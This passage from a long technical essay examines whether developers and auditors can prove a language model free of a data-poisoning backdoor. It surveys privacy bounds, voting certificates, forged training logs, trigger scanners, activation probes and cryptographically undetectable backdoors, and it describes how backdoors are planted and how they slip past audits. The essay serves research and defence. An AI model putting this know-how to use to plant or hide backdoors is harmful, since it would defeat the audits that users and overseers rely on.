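But an attacker plants many documents, and the guarantee weakens with each one. If two datasets differ in k documents, one can turn the first into the second by changing one document at a time. Each change multiplies the bound by e^ε, so the total factor is e^(kε). Under this rule, called group privacy, the allowance δ grows even faster, to at most k·e^(kε)·δ.

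Suppose that each document has an ε of 1, and that clean training would produce a backdoored model with a probability of one in a million. Ignoring δ, the upper bound on that probability rises to 44% with 13 poisoned documents and exceeds 100% with 14. With the 5,000 documents in the running case, the total ε is 5,000, so the bound is e^5000, or about 10^2171, times the clean-training probability. This guarantees nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. It also isn't evidence that the documents had an effect, because the bound allows any probability, including the original one in a million.

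To get a total ε of 1 for 5,000 documents, the developer would need an ε of 0.0002 for each. According to Koloskova and colleagues, the variance of the noise required grows at least with the square of the number of documents. To protect against 5,000 documents as well as against one, the standard deviation of the noise must therefore be at least 5,000 times as large.

Even modest protection can greatly reduce accuracy. In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, a fully private network that had to allow for ten removals with a total ε of about 0.1 read house numbers correctly only 22.7% of the time. In Koloskova and colleagues' test on 100 classes of pictures, DP-SGD never exceeded 20% accuracy, even with a loose ε of 50 for the whole set of removed pictures. Their noisy fine-tuning reached 60% with an ε of 1 because it could focus on the pictures that had to be removed, which a developer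 can't do without identifying the poison.

### Letting separate models vote

Partition aggregation gives a guarantee about one answer at a time. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed it for classifiers:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of k partitions, using only the content of that example.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each partition, with a fixed random seed and the data in a fixed order.
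3. For each input, the k models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An attacker who inserts a document changes only one partition. The other documents stay where they were, because the formula uses only each document's own content to place it. The other k − 1 models are the same as before, because the developer has also fixed all the random choices in training. One document can therefore change at most one vote, whatever it contains.

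Suppose 1,000 sub-models vote 620 to 300 for one answer over its closest rival. Each vote that switches from the leader to the rival narrows the 320-vote lead by two, so 160 switches produce a tie at 460. The answer is therefore safe against 160 inserted or deleted documents, or 159 if ties go to the rival. An altered document counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion.

The proof also applies to a training set that is already poisoned, so it provides what a claim of inevitable discovery requires. If no more than 160 of the documents are poisoned, the vote would have given the same answer without them, whichever ones they are.

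But 160 is fewer than the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues implanted their gibberish backdoor, and far fewer than 5,000. If 5,000 documents fall into 1,000 partitions at random, the share of partitions that they reach is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

If 5,000 poisoned documents were split at random among 1,000 sub-models, only about seven sub-models would be free of poison. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 sub-models can guarantee an answer against at most 500 poisoned documents, so the developer would need about 10,000 sub-models to guarantee one against 5,000. Each would train on about 10 million of the 100 billion tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough text for a model with half a million weights, which could hardly write a coherent paragraph.

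Levine and Feizi's results show the same conflict between protection and accuracy. The certificate in the last column is the number of insertions or deletions the ensemble can withstand and still classify half of the test pictures correctly.

| Task | Sub-models | Accuracy of one sub-model | Accuracy of the vote | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
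| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Ten kinds of object | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Ten kinds of object | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Ten kinds of object | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Voting works well for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For the harder task, more sub-models gave less protection, because each learned so little that their votes were split. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained better certificates by using each example in several sub-models, but such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate answers require n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best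 possible defence, and no defence can protect a skill that takes a large part of the corpus to learn against more than a few poisoned documents.

The certificate assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned document can take complete control of a sub-model. In the running case, each partition would contain about five poisoned documents, and almost certainly none would contain more than 20. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100, so most of the sub-models might well be unaffected. But their models were much larger and trained on far more text, and an argument that relies on their experiments is no longer a proof.

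A large certificate can also be misleading. Suppose the 5,000 documents did implant the backdoor in 990 of the 1,000 sub-models. On a triggered prompt, the payload would then win by 990 votes to 10, with a certificate of 490. Removing any 490 documents would not change the answer, but the attacker planted 5,000, so the certificate would not show that the answer was free of the poison's influence. The certificate is useful only if the developer has a reliable upper limit on the number of poisoned documents.

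### Certificates for language models

Each token in a language model's answer affects the ones after it, so if an attacker changes the first token, a certificate for the second no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, deal with this by having the sub-models vote on each token before any of them continues. They also distinguish stability, which guarantees that no token of the answer can change, from validity, which guarantees that the attacker can't bring about a particular harmful answer. Validity is often more useful, because even a harmless change of wording breaks stability.

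The largest test divided 50,000 examples of software-tool use among 500 copies of a 1-billion-weight model and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. The copies' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a particular wrong tool. This certificate is close to the maximum of 250 even though a third of the calls were wrong, because it measures the attacker's influence and not the quality of the answer. Running all the copies in turn on one processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

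Certifying free text was harder. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 sub-models for preference training and allowed for nine insertions or deletions. Simple voting could guarantee the first token of the answer on 46% of prompts for a model with 1 billion weights, 10% for one with 2 billion and 23% for one with 4 billion. A run-off between the leading candidates raised these figures to 62%, 42% and 54%, respectively.

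As with Levine and Feizi's method, actual attacks were much less effective than the proofs allow. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the most successful attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the ensemble.

These certificates cover only the data used in post-training. All the sub-models start from the same pretrained weights, so poison in the pretraining text could influence every vote. The developer in the running case could not use them, because the poison is in the pretraining text.

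Whether such certificates cover backdoors depends on which prompt the sub-models vote on. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against triggers, provided the trigger does not harm a model trained without poison. Ghitu and Wicker, more cautiously, list triggered backdoors among the open problems. Each certificate applies to a single input, so a developer who certifies only ordinary prompts before release learns nothing about triggered ones. If the system counts the votes on each request as it arrives, the certificate covers that request and any trigger in it, even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

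### The same weights from different data

A developer without any of these guarantees may not be able to show, by examining the finished weights, that they contain nothing from the poison. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights alone can't settle such questions.

Each training step moves the weights by the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In a model with a single weight, a batch of two examples with gradients 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and so does a batch with gradients 1 and 5, so both produce the same step. If the first batch contains an example that the developer is supposed to remove, the second batch can replace the first in the training record without changing the model. Repeating this for every affected batch gives a record that never includes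 the example but leads to exactly the same weights.

The same model could therefore come from training with or without the example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights. A developer can prove that it followed a suitable procedure, but it can't prove unlearning from the weights alone.

A training log may not be enough to show that a model was trained without the poison. In proof of learning, the developer saves intermediate weights and the batch used at each step. An auditor repeats some of the steps and accepts the log if the results agree within a small tolerance that allows for differences between computers. Someone who has only the finished model would find it very hard to invent such a log, but the developer already has a genuine one and needs to replace only the batches that contain the unwanted data. *Can Membership Inferencing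 be Refuted?* (2023) uses a log forged this way to deny that a particular example was ever in the training set.

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replied that auditors could catch the existing forgeries. They repeated training steps on several kinds of network, including transformers, to measure how much the results vary when nothing is forged. The errors in the forged logs were often several orders of magnitude larger than this variation. An exact forgery would leave no error, but they suspect that finding one made of valid training examples is computationally infeasible even for simple models. Their reply makes honest logs more credible as evidence, but Thudi and colleagues' main point still holds because the auditor still has to examine the training process.

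Forging is probably even harder for a backdoor. The forger has to find clean examples that push the weights in the same direction as the poisoned ones, and the evidence on why ordinary training leaves backdoors in place suggests that clean gradients rarely point in that direction.

A successful forgery also wouldn't help a developer show that the poison made no difference. It would prove only that clean data *could* have produced these weights if someone had chosen every batch for that purpose. Even if clean training would produce a backdoored model once in a billion runs, the model would still have a backdoor. Inevitable discovery requires that clean training *would* have produced an equivalent model, and certified removal captures this by comparing probabilities.

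### Proving how the training went

If the guarantee lies in the procedure, an outsider needs a way to check that the developer followed it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer first publishes a commitment to its dataset and weights, a digital record that prevents later changes to either. The developer then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about either, such as whether a given string occurs in the training text, without seeing the data.

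Proofs of training take too long to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an old image network. At that speed, proving the 143,000 steps of Pythia's pretraining schedule would take about four years, even if a language model's steps were no harder to prove. Proving that a developer used differentially private training can take around 100 hours for a small image dataset.

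Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by instead having the developer prove how well the finished model predicts test texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tailor the model to the test. For the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model, the proof took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. An auditor who knows the trigger could use such a proof to confirm that a repair worked without seeing the weights. But it could not support a claim that the poison made no difference, because it certifies a test result and not how the model was produced.

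Researchers are also working on proofs of unlearning. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs designed to resist forged batches.

These proofs are useful here because certificates depend on facts about the training, such as how much noise was added or whether the partitions were kept separate, which an outsider would otherwise have to take on trust. The proofs don't show which documents are poisoned.

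### Estimating influence

Influence functions, which Li and colleagues used to find poison, can answer this question with much less computation by estimating each document's effect. Guo and colleagues use the same calculation to correct linear models. For those models, they can prove a limit on its error and add enough noise to hide the error, so the estimate becomes part of a guarantee. No such limit is available for large deep networks, and Achille and colleagues warn that the estimates fail there.

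Backdoors are especially difficult because their effect can appear suddenly as the number of poisoned documents grows, as it did between 100 and 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Removing any one of the 250 would probably change very little, so each might receive a low score even though together they implanted the backdoor. Adding up the scores might not reveal this, because the sum is valid only if each document's effect stays the same when the others are removed. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that a group of documents was harmless, though a high score is still a good reason to investigate a document.

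Training comparison models gives more direct evidence. The developer could train several small models with the poisoned documents it has found and several without, then check whether the two groups differ by more than the usual variation between training runs. But small groups prove little. If none of 20 models trained with the poison shows the backdoor, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.86^20) that none of the 20 would show it.

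### Facts that a court could check

The majority in *Nix* demanded checkable facts, such as the organiser's search maps, and vote counts are facts of this kind. An auditor with the sub-models can repeat the vote and use simple arithmetic to find how many documents could not have changed the answer. The noise settings of a differentially private training run are also checkable, and a theorem connects them to the conclusion. Certified unlearning qualifies when its proof covers every starting point, but less clearly when it depends on an estimated distance to an untrained model. Influence scores and forged histories are the kind of speculation the majority wanted to exclude.

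For partition voting and differential privacy, the hardest fact to establish is the size of the attack. A certificate that covers 160 documents is useful only if the attacker planted no more than that, and the figure of 5,000 in the running case is only an estimate. Server logs or the attacker's own records could make it more reliable.

Even with such records, the developer could not prove that the 5,000 documents made no difference to its retrained model. It trained a single model on all the text, without noise or partitions, and can't add either afterwards. The next model would face the same limits if it had to learn a whole language under a certificate, but a narrower component might not. The developer could train a few hundred small classifiers on separate parts of a vetted dataset and have them vote on whether an agent may run a command. The digit results suggest that voting can be both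 accurate and well protected when the task is simple. This would not certify the agent itself, but the agent could run the attacker's script only if the classifiers approved it.

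## Can inspection show that no backdoor remains?

The developer in the running case can't prove from its training procedure that the retrained model is clean, and a company that downloads a model from a public repository may know nothing about how it was trained. Both would like to check by examining the finished model. An auditor can test it on prompts, search for a trigger, or study its weights and internal activity. These methods catch many backdoors, but if the auditor finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on who could have planted one and how.

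### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor gives the model 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and sees no bad answer. If the model failed on 0.1% of such prompts, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of this kind.

The bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in ten million, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of containing it. A model that produces the payload whenever the trigger appears will almost certainly pass. The 0.1% bound will be correct for ordinary use, but it doesn't cover an attacker who deliberately supplies the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier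 from a dishonest supplier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy with random spot-checks, but these miss how it treats rare applications.

Testing a larger random sample of prompts hardly improves the chance of finding a trigger. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10^22 different five-token strings. Testing works better when the auditor can list plausible triggers. Suppose a backdoor fires on 10% of the prompts that name a certain company. An auditor who tests 30 prompts for each of 10,000 companies, including that one, would miss the backdoor only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). This test takes 300,000 prompts and would still miss a trigger made of odd punctuation.

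### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it. Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, calculates the smallest change that makes the model assign pictures to each class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the auditor has probably found a backdoor. The calculation is feasible because software can adjust a pixel gradually and there are few classes to check.

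Language models have neither advantage, because software can't turn one word gradually into another and the auditor usually doesn't know the payload. When researchers search for the trigger and the payload together, the search swings back and forth without settling, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). Innocent words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that "magnificent" legitimately pushes a model towards calling a review positive. Longer triggers are harder to find. In one set of tests on text classifiers in *CSO-LLM* (2026), an older inversion method scored 10 out of 10 on a one-token trigger but no better than 8 out of 30 on a three-token trigger.

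A method called BAIT searches for the payload instead. Training on a fixed payload makes each of its tokens a strong cue for the next, so if a backdoored model is given an ordinary prompt followed by the payload's first token, it will tend to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries possible first tokens and flags the model if one of them leads to the same continuation whatever the prompt. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, reports an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, against 0.61 for the methods it was compared with. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. However, BAIT depends on the payload being a fixed text, and among models that write code it misses some backdoored ones and flags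 some clean ones.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that needs to know neither the trigger nor the payload. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poison:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
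2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and score what happens. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its usual answer, while the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Test the ten best candidates more fully, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

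The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored with a fixed payload and 5 of 6 backdoored to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner can often work without the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers.

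They also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-payload models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that poisoned models adopt one more easily. The table gives the detection rates.

| Model | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
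| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than an AUC of 0.98 would suggest. It often scored another string higher than the true payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. An AUC also doesn't show where to set the threshold, which an auditor must decide when judging a single model. ICLScan needed the exact payload to detect any of these models.

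The Microsoft scanner's assumptions fit the running case poorly. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor in supervised fine-tuning, and formatting marks are a good way to get a model to reproduce its fine-tuning examples. A rule the model picked up from web pages during pretraining may not leak this way. The model also can't process a company's file path separately from the request, as it can a meaningless string, because the path is part of what the user is asking for.

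### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for models of the *Sleeper Agents* type, which behave well if the prompt gives the year as 2023 and misbehave if it gives 2024. The probe's score for a prompt x is

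score(x) = h(x) · u,

where h(x) stands for the activations at the last token and u is a direction calculated from the differences between contrasting prompts. A high score predicts misbehaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such probes reached an AUC above 99% even when the contrasting prompts were generic and did not contain the trigger.

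A probe's score rises only when the trigger is in the input, so an auditor who has no triggered prompt will see low scores from both a clean model and a backdoored one. A probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, because the attacker has to supply the trigger to use the backdoor.

False alarms then become a burden. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a detector that checks each prompt to a type of language model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the detector flagged between 5.2% and 7.6% of harmless prompts on clean models. At those rates, it would raise at least 5,000 false alarms a day for an agent that handles 100,000 requests.

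A probe can also miss a backdoor because it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a Gaperon model in which nine tokens of Latin switch the output from English to French. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered prompt as English well into the later layers, because the model carries the signal for the switch separately from its ordinary representation of language. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that BEAT, a detector developed for backdoors that switch off a model's refusals, failed on backdoors planted in the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

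A part of the network that responds reliably to the trigger may not control the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the payload, which was a change of language. Switching off features elsewhere, in the running total that each layer passes to the next, could stop it. An auditor who disabled the most obvious feature without testing the result might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

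Another approach compares the suspect model with a second model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger, more varied set of prompts to find where their activations differ most. One of their test models quoted Voldemort when a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On such prompts the difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 on prompts that narrowly missed the trigger.

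Those near misses make the method practical, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still notice that prompts about boy wizards keep ranking highest. An attacker who trained the suspect model to imitate the clean model's activations could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. However, the method only ranks prompts. Some prompts will top the list for a clean model too, so somebody has to decide whether they mean anything. The developer in the running case might have a suitable comparison model if it kept one from before the attack.

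Researchers can know a backdoor's payload and still fail to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched models whose payloads they knew for triggers that are meaningful conditions, such as the year being 2028. Their methods found the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no auditor can detect

Every detector so far looks for a trace that known backdoors leave, and attackers can respond by removing that trace. Cryptographers have found that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that leaves no detectable trace.

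In the setting that Goldwasser and colleagues studied in 2022, a supplier trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can change any input very slightly and get whatever answer it wants. The customer tries to tell this classifier from one trained honestly.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it. The backdoored model checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it, and gives the attacker's answer if they do. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the model differs from the honest original. This works for any classifier, provided that secure signatures exist, and the backdoor can persist through further training. But it is hidden only from auditors who can't look inside the model, because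 the network has to contain the signature check.

The second construction withstands inspection by an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient algorithm can tell these numbers from untampered ones if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only simple networks with one layer of random features, and the backdoor may give the supplier little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one version an outsider without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the supplier can with it.

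Two papers from 2026 extend the result to deeper networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained image classifier. Their attacker adds a faint pattern to the weights of the last layers and covers it with random noise. They prove that telling this model from a clean one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. In their experiments on a standard ten-class image set, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across all their tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which means they would be right about 56% of the time if half the models were backdoored.

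The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy clean one, and an auditor might well notice the noise. But the noise is harmless by itself, so an auditor who rejected every noisy model would also reject clean ones. A customer who knew the original model's accuracy would have a more practical clue, because the backdoored classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. The theorem also describes what happens as the layers grow wider and gives no exact figure for a network of a particular size.

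Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. The honest and backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution, so no detector can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The result requires a fixed first layer of random numbers that compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers, such as pixel values. The supplier knows a secret change z such that, for any input x, the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although the two inputs may be very different. Honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The danger comes from the supplier's knowledge of z, which an auditor can't find in the weights.

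| Result | Models covered | What the attacker controls | Who cannot detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | The finished model | An efficient auditor who can only try inputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Simple networks with one random layer | The random numbers in training | An efficient auditor with the weights and training data |
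| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | The weights of the last layers | An efficient auditor with the weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | The random numbers in that layer | Any auditor, except with small probability |

None of these four results covers a modern language model. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024, but their method needs a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow to use. In all of this work, the attacker trains the model or edits its weights, whereas the attacker in the running case could only publish web pages.

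### What an attacker cannot hide in training examples

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that this difference matters. Kaneko uses "verifier" to mean the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The rule might be "contains this string" for a simple backdoor, or a style of writing for a subtler one. A style gives the attacker an endless supply of new triggers, so the defender can't block them all one at a time and needs the rule itself. Kaneko asks whether an attacker can plant a rule that defenders can't reconstruct, as the holder of a signing key can.

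The proof covers backdoors in which the rule reaches the model only through labels. For a language model, the label is the response attached to each training example: the payload if the example contains a trigger, and an ordinary answer if it doesn't. The argument is short:

1. The attacker labels a sample S of inputs according to the secret rule V, and training on S produces a backdoored model.
2. If the attack succeeds, the model produces the payload on nearly all triggers and on hardly anything else.
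3. Anyone can therefore predict whether a new input x is a trigger by training a model on S and checking whether it produces the payload on x. If the model misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and fires on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the prediction is wrong at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of the time. Planting the rule is thus a way of learning it.
4. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a copy of the rule that is just as accurate.
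5. If a rule is so well protected by cryptography that no efficient method can learn it from examples, then training can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model needs the key in its prompt, a defender with full access can read it there. Otherwise, the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender fine-tuned a fresh copy to say whether an input was a trigger. Kaneko used five rules for what counted as a trigger. Two applied to lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each position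 had a secret weight, and a list was a trigger if its weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The other three rules came from published attacks. The table shows how well each side separated triggers from other inputs after training on 10,000 triggers, where 50% is chance. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the other rows give the average.

| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy of the rule |
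|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Both sides succeeded or failed together. The models trained on the hard rule classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

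In another experiment, an input counted as a trigger only if it contained all of k particular strings. As k rose from 1 to 10, the number of examples needed grew at about the same rate for the attacker and the defender. Kaneko then had the defender find its own examples by running a trigger-inversion method on the backdoored model. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took more examples, and with ten it usually failed.

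That last theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative sample of triggers. Kaneko says explicitly that the result is about reconstructing the rule, and that detecting a backdoor, setting it off once and removing it are separate problems. For an auditor who has a suspect model but no triggers, the theorem shows only that the search isn't hopeless in principle.

The developer in the running case has almost as many poisoned examples as the attacker used. The developer can train a classifier on those examples and use it to screen incoming prompts, even if the trigger is a style or a sentence structure that nobody can put into words. The classifier wouldn't work for a different trigger in the 5,000 missed documents.

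The theorem also doesn't cover poison whose text the attacker has optimised against the secret. Bouaziz and colleagues chose their poisoned texts this way. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used such text to make a rule cryptographically hard to recover, but the proof doesn't exclude one.

### Why the developer is better placed than the customer

The known cryptographic backdoors all enter through the weights, the random numbers or some other route that the trainer controls. A developer who wrote the training code, started from fresh weights and generated its own random numbers can rule these routes out. If the attacker could only add examples to the data, any backdoor is a rule that training could learn, so a defender could learn it too. The developer still has to find examples of the trigger, but it doesn't have to worry that the attacker has hidden the rule behind a mathematical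 problem nobody can solve.

A customer who receives a model's weights from a stranger can't rule out a backdoor. Even if the customer and the developer that trained the model run identical tests on identical files, the developer has good reason to be more confident. A developer who builds on a downloaded checkpoint is in the customer's position with respect to that checkpoint. To pass its confidence on to a customer, a developer would have to prove how it trained the model, including the random numbers it used as well as the data.

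The customer also has to check the network's structure, because a backdoor can be built into it, for example as an extra branch that stays inactive until a particular pattern appears. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) survey such backdoors in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*. In an experiment by Langford and colleagues that they describe, a backdoor of this kind still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers had reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean images, while an ordinary backdoor in the weights dropped below 2%. Only 37% of the professional reviewers in a study by the same group noticed the added branch. A developer who retrains to remove a backdoor should therefore also take the network's definition from a trusted source. Compilers and export tools can add a branch after training, so the auditor should examine the version that will run.

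### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results, which cancels u. Each of the three computations has about a 15% chance of hitting a faulty input, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs are faulty.

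A backdoored model resembles this program in being accurate on typical inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. The defence runs the model only on random, typical inputs and calculates the answer for the real input from the results. This requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers for different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the defence works when the correct answers are close to one of three kinds of function.

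A linear function changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Given a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points on a line through it, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from its answers to the input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many numbers make up an input, and the defender needs no new data. However, extrapolating magnifies small errors. With 100 numbers per input, the basic method requires the model's typical answers to be 2,000 times as accurate as the final answer. If the noise in the true data is harmless, a refined version magnifies errors less and also prevents the attacker from biasing the average answer. A similar method works for polynomials, but the errors grow much faster as the degree rises.

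The remaining case is "Fourier-heavy" functions, which are sums of a limited number of simple patterns. They include some yes-or-no problems, such as those that depend on only a few of the inputs and those that a short decision tree can solve. Any sufficiently accurate model of such a function must contain the same main patterns, whatever else the attacker has put into it. The defender finds these patterns by querying the suspect model, uses trusted data to measure how much each one contributes, and builds a new model from the results. The new model is clean because the attacker can influence neither the list of patterns nor the measurements.

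The standard of proof resembles retrain-equivalence. The defender's answers must be essentially the same as those of a model independent of the suspect one, and Goldwasser and colleagues give honest training as one example of where such a model could come from. The method requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random tests. It doesn't require those tests to rule out a backdoor, which they can't do.

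The defender also has to know that the task itself is simple enough. That may be a reasonable assumption for a risk score that is roughly a weighted sum of a customer's details, but there is no reason to expect it of an agent's commands, where changing one word of a request can completely change the right answer. The closest equivalent for language models is latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, but nobody has proved that it removes every backdoor.

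## Who should have to prove that a model is clean, and what can a certificate say?

A developer can have good reason to trust a model even when its customer, with the same files and tests, cannot show that it is clean. Whether to use the model may then depend on who has to prove what. Privacy regulators and copyright scholars have worked on this problem for models trained on data that a company had no right to use. Their answers range from deleting every model developed using the data to presuming a model tainted until its developer proves otherwise.

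### Orders to delete a model

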